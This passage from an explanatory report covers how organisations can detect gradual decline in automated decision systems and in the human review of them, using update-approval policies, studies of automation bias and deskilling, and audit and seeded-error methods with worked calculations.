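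BAC therefore sets a budget for the whole series. Feng and colleagues count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with *any* previously approved version, and they limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in a window of 15 time points. Testing a candidate uses part of this budget, which becomes available again once the test leaves the window. Divided evenly, the budget allows each candidate roughly a 1.3% chance of wrongful approval. The policy compares a candidate with the oldest approved version first and stops at the first failure, so it can make many comparisons without increasing that risk.

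BABR enlarges the budget when a version proves superior to the current benchmark and replaces it. If approval alone were enough, a developer could enlarge the budget by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other.

### What the simulations found

The first simulation was designed to produce bio-creep. The margin was 0.05, or five percentage points, for both sensitivity and specificity. Each proposed update was 2.5 points worse than its predecessor on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Each update was acceptable compared with its predecessor, but after two updates both measures were 1.25 points lower than at the start. The second update was therefore unacceptable compared with the original, because it improved neither measure.

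The second simulation was meant to be more realistic, because a developer is unlikely to submit only bad updates. The proposed versions improved for the first 15 time points, then worsened for ten, improved for ten, and so on. Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times, with 200 time points per run in the first and 100 in the second. The table gives the average performance of the last approved version, with "No updates" as the starting point.

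| Policy | Worsening updates: sensitivity / specificity | Alternating updates: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 78.8% / 78.7% | 69.7% / 69.7% |
| Reset | 71.5% / 71.9% | 80.1% / 80.1% |
| Baseline | 77.9% / 77.8% | 74.9% / 74.9% |
| BAC | 77.8% / 78.1% | 79.9% / 79.9% |
| BABR | 77.7% / 78.2% | 79.9% / 79.9% |

With worsening updates, Reset approved about nine on average and lost roughly seven points on both measures. The other policies approved about one and lost at most roughly one point on either measure.

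Baseline failed when the updates alternated because it compared each update only with the first version, which protects the original level of performance but not later improvements. The system had started at about 70% and improved by about ten points, so a later version could lose much of that improvement and still beat the original. Baseline approved about 42 updates, compared with about two under BAC, and the system's performance rose and fell with the quality of the developer's proposals.

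In the twelve-release example, suppose that early updates had raised accuracy from 95% to 97% before the half-point losses began. If the test allowed releases to score up to one point below the original, accuracy could fall to 94%, three points below its best, before a release failed. An organisation that makes only a few updates a year can prevent this without implementing all of BAC. It can test each candidate against the original, the best version so far and the current one, and require it to pass all three tests.

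The stricter policies delay good updates as well as bad ones. In another simulation, a developer kept retraining a model on a growing set of data, which mostly improved it. Average sensitivity over the run was 82.5% under BAC and 92.2% when every update went through untested. Most of that gap came from testing updates at all, since Reset reached only 84.0%. All the policies ended at around 95%. Feng and colleagues conclude that the safeguards do not substantially reduce the ability to approve beneficial updates, which is fair when they are compared with the simpler tests. But patients treated before the updates were approved would have had a less accurate system than the developer could have supplied.

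These results come from updates designed to expose each policy's weaknesses, so we can't infer from them how often real products decline in this way. The main analysis also assumes that the patient population and the source of data stay constant, which may not be true outside a simulation. To test this, the researchers simulated candidates that were worse than the approved version on average but better at certain times. BAC approved some of them during their good periods, and average performance was 68.7%, compared with 71.1% for a system that was never updated. The researchers recommend checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before relying on BAC or BABR.

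The study also assumes that the data used for testing represent current patients, and it does not address unreliable labels. In one of its examples, a blood test for cancer, the label is whether a patient is diagnosed within 30 months, and the test result may influence what doctors do.

Labels taken from reviewers' corrections would be even worse. If reviewers caught 80% of the old version's errors but catch only half of the new version's, a new version with a 3% error rate will have a recorded rate of 1.5%, slightly lower than the 1.6% recorded for an old version with a 2% error rate. Every approval test therefore needs correct answers from a source other than those corrections.

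BAC and BABR cannot control errors indefinitely without holding back many good updates. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could do a full analysis every couple of years and let an automatic policy handle the updates in between.

### Reusing the same test cases

A stored test set becomes less reliable each time developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose a developer builds 20 equally accurate versions, and for any two of them, one is right and the other wrong on 3% of cases. If the developer tests all 20 on the same 1,000 cases and keeps the highest scorer, that version will appear about 0.7 points more accurate than it is, because it happened to suit those cases. If an update is allowed to lose up to one point of accuracy, this overestimate could hide most of that loss.

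The problem gets worse if developers study the cases a version got wrong and adjust the next version until it gets them right. The score rises, but performance on new cases may not improve. This overfitting to the test set can happen without any intent to cheat.

The BAC and BABR policies avoid it by using only data collected after the developer has proposed a version. Feng and colleagues also discuss methods from machine learning competitions, where many contestants submit models for scoring on the same hidden data. Those methods limit how much contestants can learn about that data from their scores. Their drawback for long-running systems is that old test cases cannot be used to evaluate a version that needs information nobody recorded at the time.

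An organisation can keep two sets of test cases, one open and one hidden. Developers can use the open set freely to find faults while they work. Someone outside the development team holds the hidden set, uses it only for the final decision on a release and logs every use. The hidden set needs new cases periodically, since it loses value with use and stops resembling current work. When the testers replace cases, they should also run the original version of the system on the new ones. Otherwise a change in the test's difficulty could look like a change in the system, or conceal one.

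### Cases that used to be right

An update can raise overall accuracy and still introduce new errors. Suppose the old version gets 500 of 10,000 stored cases wrong. The new version corrects 170 of those but makes mistakes on 150 cases that the old version decided correctly. It makes 480 errors in total, so accuracy rises from 95.0% to 95.2%. But if 100 of the 150 new errors are in a group with only 500 cases in the set, that group's error rate could have risen by as much as 20 percentage points.

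Updates to the Australian benefit software produced newly broken cases. The department had released corrections for two errors that kept job seekers in the penalty zone for too long. In February 2024, staff found that these corrections had caused a third error. When an official removed a demerit point, the software no longer released the person from the penalty zone as it should have. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, 73 people received 99 incorrect penalties as a result.

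Testers who compare only the totals will miss cases that an update breaks. They should run the old and new versions on the same stored cases, list every case where the answer changes from right to wrong, and check which people and types of decision those cases involve. In software that applies fixed rules, any such change is a defect and should block the release. A learned model is harder to judge because retraining usually changes some borderline decisions in both directions. For these models, the organisation can limit the share of newly broken cases, with a lower limit for serious errors and separate limits for each group of people.

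Some test cases should allow no errors. For the Australian software, these might include a person who reconnects on the last permitted day, a person whose demerit has just been removed, and a person who has no reasonable excuse but whose circumstances an official must consider. In the last case, the test should check that the software waits for the official's decision instead of automatically cancelling the payment.

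A clean result on such a list is only limited evidence about other cases. If a new version breaks none of 300 randomly chosen cases that used to be right, the true rate of newly broken cases could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a system that makes 10,000 decisions a week, that would mean up to about 100 new errors every week. This calculation doesn't apply to handpicked cases, because they are not a random sample, although they are better at finding faults that someone has anticipated.

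### Updates nobody announced

An organisation can run an approval test only if it knows about the update. Many organisations now use models that run on a supplier's computers, where the supplier can replace the model, change its instructions or adjust a filter without the customer noticing, and the name of the service may stay the same. A manufacturer may also have reasons to keep changing its product. Feng and colleagues note that makers of medical products have used changes of little benefit to make comparison difficult for competitors.

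A customer can look for unannounced changes by sending the same stored cases to the system at regular intervals and comparing the new answers with the earlier ones. If the system always gives identical answers to identical inputs, a single difference proves that something has changed. Many language models give varying answers to the same input, so the customer first has to measure their normal variation.

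Suppose a system is rerun each week on 500 stored cases, and 1% of its answers, an average of five a week, normally differ from the stored answers. An unannounced update then raises this to 4%, or 20 a week. An alarm set at 12 changed answers would go off in about 0.5% of ordinary weeks and about 98% of weeks after the update. The check needs no new labels or human reviewers, and it can detect a sudden change within days even when the outcomes of real decisions take months to arrive.

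This only shows that the system's answers have changed. To find out whether they are worse, someone has to compare the changed answers with the right ones, which is quick if those are already on file. The check also covers only the stored cases. All 500 answers may stay the same even if an update affects unusual inputs, or if the customer's own data feed has a fault and the test cases bypass that feed. Sending some of the cases through the full process, from the original application to the final decision, covers more of the places where a change could occur.

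A slow series of supplier updates creates the same problem as the twelve releases. If the customer replaces the stored answers after each harmless-looking change, later comparisons will miss the drift that has already built up. The customer should keep the original version's answers and compare each week's answers with both the original and the most recent stored answers.

Contracts can make it easier to test updates. A customer can ask for a version that the supplier will not alter, advance notice of any replacement, and a period in which both versions are available. The overlap matters most because it lets the customer run both versions on the same recent cases. Once the supplier withdraws the old version, the customer has only its stored answers and cannot find out how it would have decided other cases.

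## How human review weakens while it still appears to work

Reviewers' performance can change as much as a system's. Over time, they may review a smaller share of decisions, which lowers *r*, or catch fewer of the errors in those they review, which lowers *d*. Ordinary records show a fall in *r* but not a fall in *d*.

### More cases for the same staff

A growing workload can lower either number. Suppose a team has 8,000 minutes a week to review 1,000 decisions, of which 2% are wrong. Each decision gets eight minutes, which in Lijo's model of review time is enough to find 80% of the errors. The number of decisions then doubles while the team stays the same size.

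| Situation | Minutes per reviewed decision | *r* | *d* | Errors caught | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 8 | 100% | 80% | 16 | 4 |
| Review a random half | 8 | 50% | 80% | 16 | 24 |
| Review everything twice as fast | 4 | 100% | 55% | 22 | 18 |

In this model, reviewing every case faster catches more errors than reviewing only half of them, because the first minutes spent on a case catch the most errors. But it also hides the problem, because the log still shows a review share of 100% and corrections rise from 16 to 22, while escaped errors rise from 4 to 18. If the team reviews only half the cases, more errors escape, but the log shows the drop in review share.

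The 55% follows from the model's assumptions, and real reviewers may need several minutes just to open the documents. Research supports the direction of the effect better than its size. In its survey of earlier work, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that time pressure and complex tasks may make people rely too much on automated advice. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* warns that a nominal human check is not enough when clinicians lack the time to question a system's outputs or face too many recommendations. Neither paper gives a figure for how many more errors people miss with each minute of review time they lose.

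### Complacency and automation bias

Even reviewers who have enough time may check an automated system less once they expect it to be right, which is called automation complacency. A related problem is automation bias, in which people follow a system's output despite available information that contradicts it. A benefits officer makes an error of commission by rejecting a valid claim because the software marked it as fraudulent, and an error of omission by paying a fraudulent claim because the software raised no warning.

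The standard review of this research is *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. They concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not cure it. They also found that automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions did not reliably prevent it.

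Complacency appears mainly when people have several tasks competing for their attention, as Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed in a 1993 experiment. Participants carried out simulated flight tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than those whose system varied in reliability. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, participants noticed failures efficiently in both conditions.

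The evidence suggests that a benefits officer who reviews decisions between phone calls is at greater risk of missing errors than one who spends an hour only on reviews. It also suggests that a long record of steady performance, which managers would normally welcome, leads people to stop checking. But much of this evidence comes from simulators and computer tasks that last minutes or hours, so it should be applied with some caution to a year of office work.

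The order in which people see information can have a similar effect. Someone who sees the system's answer before forming their own may use it as a starting point and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared answers from more than 420 members of the public with those of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model, on questions about expert knowledge, long texts and deception. For 191 questions on which the model had low confidence, they also collected answers from people who had seen the model's two most likely answers with short explanations.

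On the 122 of these questions used for testing, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% without the suggestions to 38.3% with them. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly and 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong, though the smaller gain could have been chance (p = 0.213). Participants also anchored on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was right.

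Xu and colleagues interpret the uneven gains as over-reliance, but the figures don't show that wrong suggestions made people less accurate on average, and the fact that only one gain was statistically significant doesn't prove that the two differ. Many participants could not have corrected the model even without over-reliance. The model got 31.1% of the wider set of questions wrong, and the majority of unaided people were right on only about 29% of those questions. For lay reviewers of difficult material, *d* can be low from the first day, before complacency has time to develop.

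### Rare errors are easier to miss

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, even if they are trying hard. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

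Later experiments gave conflicting evidence about the cause. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let participants correct their previous answer, and the extra misses largely disappeared, which suggests that many were hasty key presses. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) let people do the same in harder searches, and they still missed many of the rare targets.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar effect in a hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a breast screening service's normal work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half of them showed cancer, they missed 12%. The setting had also changed, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. Still, this is stronger evidence than the luggage task, because the radiologists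 were experts doing their usual job.

The rare-target effect makes review less effective as a system improves, but it doesn't usually cancel the improvement. At the miss rates Wolfe and colleagues measured, people who search 1,000 images miss 16 tools when 10% of the images contain one, and three when 1% do. The effect should make a general decline somewhat easier to notice, since errors become easier to spot as they become more common. A new type of error is more dangerous because it starts out rare, and reviewers who are used to other mistakes have little experience finding it. These are inferences from visual searches, and no one has shown that the same miss rates apply to reading loan files or benefit claims.

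### The cost of paying for vigilance

A reviewer who checks hundreds of correct decisions has less reason to keep looking for errors. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, call the economic consequence the human-AI contracting paradox. When a system is rarely wrong, an employer can hardly tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything, so it costs more to pay for careful review as the system improves.

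Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out a general version of the argument. A simple case shows how it works:

1. Reading a decision carefully costs the reviewer effort worth an amount *c*. The employer cannot see this effort, so it pays a bonus *B* whenever the final decision is right.
2. A reviewer who approves everything unread gets the bonus with probability 1 − *e*, where *e* is the system's error rate.
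3. A careful reviewer also corrects a share *d* of the errors, and so gets the bonus with probability 1 − *e* + *e* × *d*.
4. Careful reading therefore raises the chance of a bonus by only *e* × *d*. It is worth the reviewer's effort if *B* × *e* × *d* is at least *c*, which means that *B* must be at least *c* / (*e* × *d*).

Suppose careful reading costs the reviewer 50 cents' worth of effort and catches 80% of errors.

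| System's error rate | Decisions read per error caught | Smallest bonus per right decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5 | $6.25 |
| 2% | 62.5 | $31.25 |
| 0.5% | 250 | $125 |

An employer that pays reviewers a bonus whenever a decision is right will pay it nearly every time, because nearly every decision is right. At an error rate of 0.5%, the employer would have to spend about $125 per decision to get 50 cents' worth of attention from the reviewer.

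Spot checks don't solve this problem, because if the employer verifies one decision in ten and pays a bonus only on those, the bonus has to be ten times as large. Yin and colleagues also considered more complicated schemes, such as a bonus for reaching a target accuracy. They proved that if a scheme depends only on accuracy and never pays less for more right answers, the expected pay needed to maintain a given effort grows without limit as errors disappear. The minimum they derive for these schemes grows more slowly than the figures in the table. When the reviewer is indifferent to risk, it grows with the logarithm of 1/*e*.

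According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, an employer in this position may reasonably limit its use of AI, drop human review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The less reliable system can lead to fewer wrong decisions if reviewers catch enough of its errors. For example, if it is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, 0.4% of decisions are wrong when they take effect, compared with 0.5% for a system that is wrong 0.5% of the time and has no human review.

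The argument rests on the strong assumptions that reviewers care only about pay and effort, that they know the system's error rate, and that their pay can fall to zero but no lower. If the employer could fine a reviewer $31.25 for each escaped error, the incentive at a 2% error rate would be the same as in the table, and the scheme would cost far less. The threat of dismissal or of losing a professional licence works partly like a fine, and many reviewers care about the people whose cases they handle. The model gives good reason to doubt that a bonus for accuracy will keep reviewers alert, but it doesn't establish how alert they are.

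It also suggests why a decline could continue unnoticed. When a system's error rate rises, careful reading becomes worthwhile again, but reviewers act on what they believe the error rate to be. Those who have stopped reading are unlikely to discover that the actual rate has changed. Yin and colleagues propose mixing in cases with known errors and paying reviewers a bonus for catching them, so that the reward for looking doesn't depend on the system's accuracy.

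### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested a related theory on professional recruiters. The theory says that a person can follow an AI's advice or spend effort to be certain of the right answer, and makes the effort only if the advice leaves enough doubt. The person always checks a useless AI and doesn't need to check a perfect one, but between these extremes, a better AI can lead to worse decisions because the person checks less often.

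Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters for an hour each, at their usual rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 job applications on mathematical ability alone. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each had a right answer. Dell'Acqua randomly gave the recruiters no AI, an AI that was about 75% accurate, one that was about 85% accurate, or a perfect one, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The main analysis covered the last 32 applications, after a practice period with feedback, and left out 19 recruiters who had failed an attention check.

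Recruiters with the 75% AI spent longer on each application than those with the 85% AI and followed its advice less often. Their decisions were also more accurate, but this difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) estimates from the paper's results that recruiters made the right decision 75.4% of the time with the 75% AI, 74.4% with the 85% AI and 72.3% with no AI. Both imperfect systems improved accuracy on average, contrary to the claim in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, quoted by Collins, that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI.

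Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The result only just reached statistical significance, and the instructions differed in wording as well as in the stated accuracy. Recruiters with the better AI read that it had performed "very well", while the others read that it had performed "well". He thinks the differences in time and effort are more likely to replicate.

The image of sleeping recruiters also doesn't fit the results well, because recruiters often disagreed with the AI, and on balance their disagreements did harm. The better AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, but recruiters who used it were right about 74% of the time. On Collins's figures, they must have replaced right answers with wrong ones in at least 10% of applications. An employer would have been badly mistaken to treat a high override rate here as a sign of careful review.

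### Loss of skill

A one-hour experiment is too short for recruiters to lose their skill at judging applications. Over months or years, people who do a task less often may become worse at it, which researchers call deskilling. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "irony of automation". Operators get less practice as a machine does more, but they still have to take over when it fails.

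Some of the best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths during the procedure. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

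The researchers did not randomly assign doctors or periods, so something other than the AI could have caused the drop. One possibility is workload. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and tired doctors may find fewer adenomas even if they have lost no skill. The patients examined without AI in the second period may also have differed from those in the first. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose much skill, but long enough to change habits of attention.

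The study also measured how well doctors worked alone, not how well they corrected an AI. The two abilities probably overlap, since a doctor who can't find a growth unaided can't notice that the AI has missed it. An organisation has reason to be concerned if its reviewers no longer decide any cases without the system, but it can't use this study to estimate how much *d* will fall.

### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

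People don't always follow a faulty system. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool to help its child-welfare hotline staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. The tool estimated risk from administrative records and showed staff a score from 1 to 20. If it rated a child's risk of placement outside the home at 18 or above, it labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". Staff could decline to investigate such a case only with a supervisor's approval.

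For some time, a software fault set some of the model's inputs to zero when the real values were higher. De-Arteaga and her colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the staff had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding cases in which the staff had no choice or no score. Most of the errors in the scores were small.

The tool clearly influenced decisions. Staff had investigated 58% of the cases that would have deserved the mandatory label before its introduction, and they investigated 71% of such cases afterwards. But they did not follow it blindly:

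| Cases labelled mandatory on screen | Investigated | Label overridden |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 66% | 34% |
| Those where the recalculated score did not justify the label | 57% | 43% |

Staff were better at correcting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. They investigated cases that should have carried the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score was displayed. Social workers' later visits supported these judgements. In the same score range, social workers opened a welfare case after more than half of the investigations where the tool had understated the risk, compared with 15% of the others.

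These results do not measure how often staff detected wrong scores. A score is "wrong" here if it differs from what the model should have produced, and the model could itself misjudge a family. Staff still investigated 57% of the cases with an unjustified label. They may also have corrected for wrong scores by giving weight to what the caller said, without noticing a fault in the software. Good judgement in individual cases can limit the harm from a fault without revealing the fault.

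Several features of the work probably helped. The staff heard the calls and could look up the original records, so they had the correct information even when the tool did not. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that staff also had time to inspect those records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived. Staff could disagree with the tool, though the mandatory label made this harder. The tool displayed only a score. A summary of its inputs might have exposed the fault, or might have persuaded staff to stop checking the records.

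The kind of decision may have mattered too. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, such as deciding whether an engine has failed, where a right answer already exists. In studies of predicting human behavior, researchers have more often found algorithm aversion, a tendency to ignore a system after seeing it make mistakes. People may find it easier to disagree with a prediction they expect to be uncertain.

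This was a study of past records, so it cannot show which of these features made the difference. One strength is that it covers 17 months of real work with the tool. But the analysis of wrong scores pools those months, so it does not show whether staff became better or worse at correcting the scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues also leave open whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. If earlier experience is what mattered, the protection could fade as experienced staff leave.

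### Review practice in 2026

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, may ask permission for one action after another, and their users have to judge each request while doing other work. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Their position paper draws on other people's research and developers' accounts, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is. Practitioners have voiced the same concern. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, reports that Amazon's top security engineer considers the human approval model broken because "humans are not terribly consistent".

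Bank leaders also fear that bored employees will miss the mistakes of models that are usually right, according to *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026). This shows concern in the industry but does not establish how often employees miss errors.

Hospitals have published more figures, but few concern the quality of review. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, cites a national sample of US hospitals in which 58.1% monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024. Most of those hospitals did not check continuously for drift. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (2026) covers 50 studies. Six reported that clinicians used the system in 45% to 89% of eligible cases, and four reported that clinicians overrode 12% to 38% of alerts. Override rates alone don't show how well clinicians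 reviewed the alerts.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. None described a formal way for clinicians to continue overseeing the system after launch, although nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing. This does not establish Yesil's conclusion that oversight vanishes when the software goes live, because a study can leave out an arrangement that exists. The article also does not name the review, which makes the claim hard to check. The lack of descriptions still matters to an outside investigator, who often has only published accounts to work from and may find nothing in them about continuing review. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, lists how to measure over-reliance, alert fatigue and deskilling among the open research questions.

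### Where to expect weak review

An investigator should most suspect weak review where reviewers see the system's answer first, have no other source of information and handle many cases alongside other duties. A low system error rate adds to the risk, especially if nobody finds out when a reviewer misses an error. Investigators can check most of these conditions without testing anyone, by watching reviewers work and asking what they can see, how long they have and what happens when they disagree with the system.

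A fall in the time spent on each case is an ambiguous warning sign, because reviewers may have stopped reading or may have become faster with practice. Dell'Acqua's recruiters worked faster in the second half of the task, and their accuracy hardly changed. Reviewers' experience is not a reliable guide either, since Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among experts, while Allegheny's experienced staff handled wrong scores well.

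The evidence for these conditions is also uneven in quality. In the gauge-watching and luggage experiments, researchers could isolate a cause by controlling other factors, but participants spent minutes or hours on tasks that had no consequences for anyone. Researchers in the hospital and child-welfare studies observed real work for months but had less control over the causes. None of these studies repeatedly measured how many of an automated system's errors the same reviewers caught over months of ordinary work. An organisation can use the conditions to decide which teams to examine first, but not to calculate *d*.

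## Measuring the true error rate and what reviewers still catch

An organisation can estimate the error rate *e* by asking qualified people to decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the earlier decisions. It can estimate the reviewer detection rate *d* by planting known errors in the reviewers' work and counting how many they catch.

### Deciding a random sample again

In a blind audit, someone checks sampled decisions without seeing what the system or the first reviewer decided. It has four steps:

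1. A computer picks cases at random from everything the system has decided, including cases that reviewers approved and cases that nobody reviewed.
2. Auditors receive the information that was available when the system made each decision, but not the system's answer or the reviewer's.
3. The auditors decide each case themselves.
4. An analyst compares their answers with the system's original decisions and with the final ones.

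The share of the system's original decisions that were wrong estimates *e*. The share of final decisions that were wrong measures the errors that reviewers missed or introduced. Some organisations overwrite the system's answer when a reviewer changes it, which makes the first share impossible to calculate, so they should store both answers.

Appeals can't replace the random sample. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions, of which 120 are wrong refusals and 80 are wrong approvals. Forty of the wrongly refused people appeal, along with 60 people whom the agency was right to refuse. Then 40% of appeals succeed, although only 2% of decisions are wrong. The appeals also include none of the wrong approvals. If the agency introduces a longer appeal form, the number of successful appeals may fall without any change in the decision system.

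A sample of overrides is no better. It can show how many overrides were justified, but nothing about the errors reviewers missed.

The same problem arises when software chooses which cases to check. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared 25,104 X-rays with the radiologists' reports and flagged 5,289 for a possible discrepancy. An outside radiologist found a clinically relevant missed finding in 47 of these, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35. The confirmed misses are 0.14% of all the X-rays, which is a minimum because the experts did not check the 19,815 that the software left unflagged.

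### Checking more of the risky cases

Auditors can deliberately check more of the rare decisions with serious consequences, as long as the analyst corrects for it afterwards.

Suppose a system makes 9,000 routine decisions and 1,000 decisions to stop someone's income. Auditors check 500 of each and find five errors among the routine decisions and 50 among the income decisions. The raw error rate in the sample is 5.5%, which is much too high for the whole system because income decisions make up half the sample but only a tenth of all decisions. Each routine decision in the sample represents 18 decisions, and each income decision represents two. The estimated total is therefore 5 × 18 + 50 × 2 = 190 errors in 10,000 decisions, or 1.9%.

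This estimate is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 1,000. For decisions to stop someone's income, the estimate is more than twice as precise, because a simple random sample would contain only about 100 such decisions.

Yin and colleagues prove that if only the precision of the system-wide estimate matters, the chance of checking a case should be proportional to the square root of its expected squared error. For answers that are either right or wrong, this is the square root of the chance of error. Here the error rates are 10% and 1%, so auditors should check the riskier decisions at about 3.2 times the rate of the others, which makes them about 260 of the 1,000 audited cases.

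The rule depends on a forecast of where the errors are, and drift can make that forecast wrong. Every case should therefore have some chance of being audited, including those the system is most confident about. If auditors never check a group, no weighting can recover that group's errors.

### How many cases to audit

An audit that finds no errors still leaves some doubt about the true error rate, as does a clean run on stored test cases. If an audit of 300 random cases finds no errors, the upper 95% confidence bound on the error rate is about 1%. When no errors are found, this bound is roughly three divided by the number of cases checked.

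Detecting a rise takes more cases. To tell a new error rate *p*₁ from a known earlier rate *p*₀, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, auditors need roughly

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

| Change in error rate | Cases to audit |
|---|---|
| From a known 2% to 4% | 390 |
| From a known 2% to 3% | 1,400 |
| From a known 2% to 2.5% | 5,200 |
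| From 2% to 3%, with both rates estimated by audits | 3,000 in each period |

The last row is a reason to measure the baseline thoroughly at the start. If the original 2% comes from a small audit, a large audit later can't remove all of the uncertainty.

An organisation that wants these answers for each group of people needs this many cases in each group. Rare errors are even harder to measure. *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* calculates that 10 missed findings in 10,000 readings are consistent with a true rate from 0.48 to 1.84 per 1,000, almost a fourfold range.

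A blind audit can also estimate the detection rate *d* from real errors, since the analyst can check whether the reviewer corrected each error the auditors found. But the estimate is imprecise because the audit finds few errors. At an error rate of 2%, an audit of 1,400 reviewed cases finds about 28. If reviewers had corrected 14 of them, *d* could be anywhere from about 33% to 67%.

### X-rays that no radiologist reads

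Audits matter most where nobody reviews the decisions. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) considers software that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist. UK law currently prohibits this because it requires a human operator to sign each report.

If the law changed, hospitals could no longer find the software's mistakes by comparing its reports with the radiologists'. Adverse event reports would probably not be enough, since people report few of the problems that involve medical devices. Nash and colleagues therefore suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays the software called normal.

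*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* doesn't specify how large the selection should be, but its figures allow a rough calculation. It cites studies in which classification software flagged more than 99% of abnormal X-rays but recognised only 28% to 67% of normal ones as normal. It also reports that between 1% and 20% of chest X-rays show an abnormality. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 X-rays, of which 1,000 are abnormal. Software that flags 99% of the abnormal ones and clears half of the normal ones will clear 4,500 normal X-rays and 10 abnormal ones. If it later flags only 97% of abnormal X-rays, it will wrongly clear 30 instead of 10.

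If radiologists read 1,400 of the cleared X-rays, they should find about three abnormal ones before the decline and nine after it. An alarm set at seven would have about a 4% chance of going off before the decline and an 82% chance after it.

But 1,400 X-rays are nearly a third of those the software had cleared, which radiologists would otherwise have read. The required sample size hardly depends on the total number of X-rays, so a group of hospitals with 100,000 X-rays could run the same check by reading about 3% of the cleared ones. A small hospital would have to pool its results with other hospitals, give up much of the saved time or wait longer for an answer.

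The radiologists should also not know which X-rays come from the audit, so hospitals could mix the audit X-rays into the ordinary worklist. Nash and colleagues suggest randomly allocating normal X-rays to radiologists for another reason: those who see only abnormal ones may lose their sense of what normal looks like.

### Planting known errors

A seeded case is a known wrong decision placed among real work to see whether reviewers catch it. Suppose people review all of a system's decisions and override 1.6% of them. If the same reviewers catch 45 of 100 seeded errors, the estimated detection rate is 45%. The implied error rate is 1.6% / 0.45, or about 3.6%, so about 2.0% of decisions are errors that reviewers miss.

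With 100 seeded cases, the 95% interval for *d* runs from about 36% to 55%, which puts the error rate between about 2.9% and 4.5%. The calculation also treats every override as a caught error. If a check shows that one in ten overrides replaced a right decision with a wrong one, reviewers caught errors in only 1.44% of decisions and the estimate falls to 3.2%.

Yin and colleagues use the same logic when reviewers check only some cases and catch errors at different rates in different types of case. Each correction counts as 1 / (chance of review × detection rate) errors. If reviewers check half the cases in a group and catch 40% of the errors in the cases they check, each correction in that group counts as five errors.

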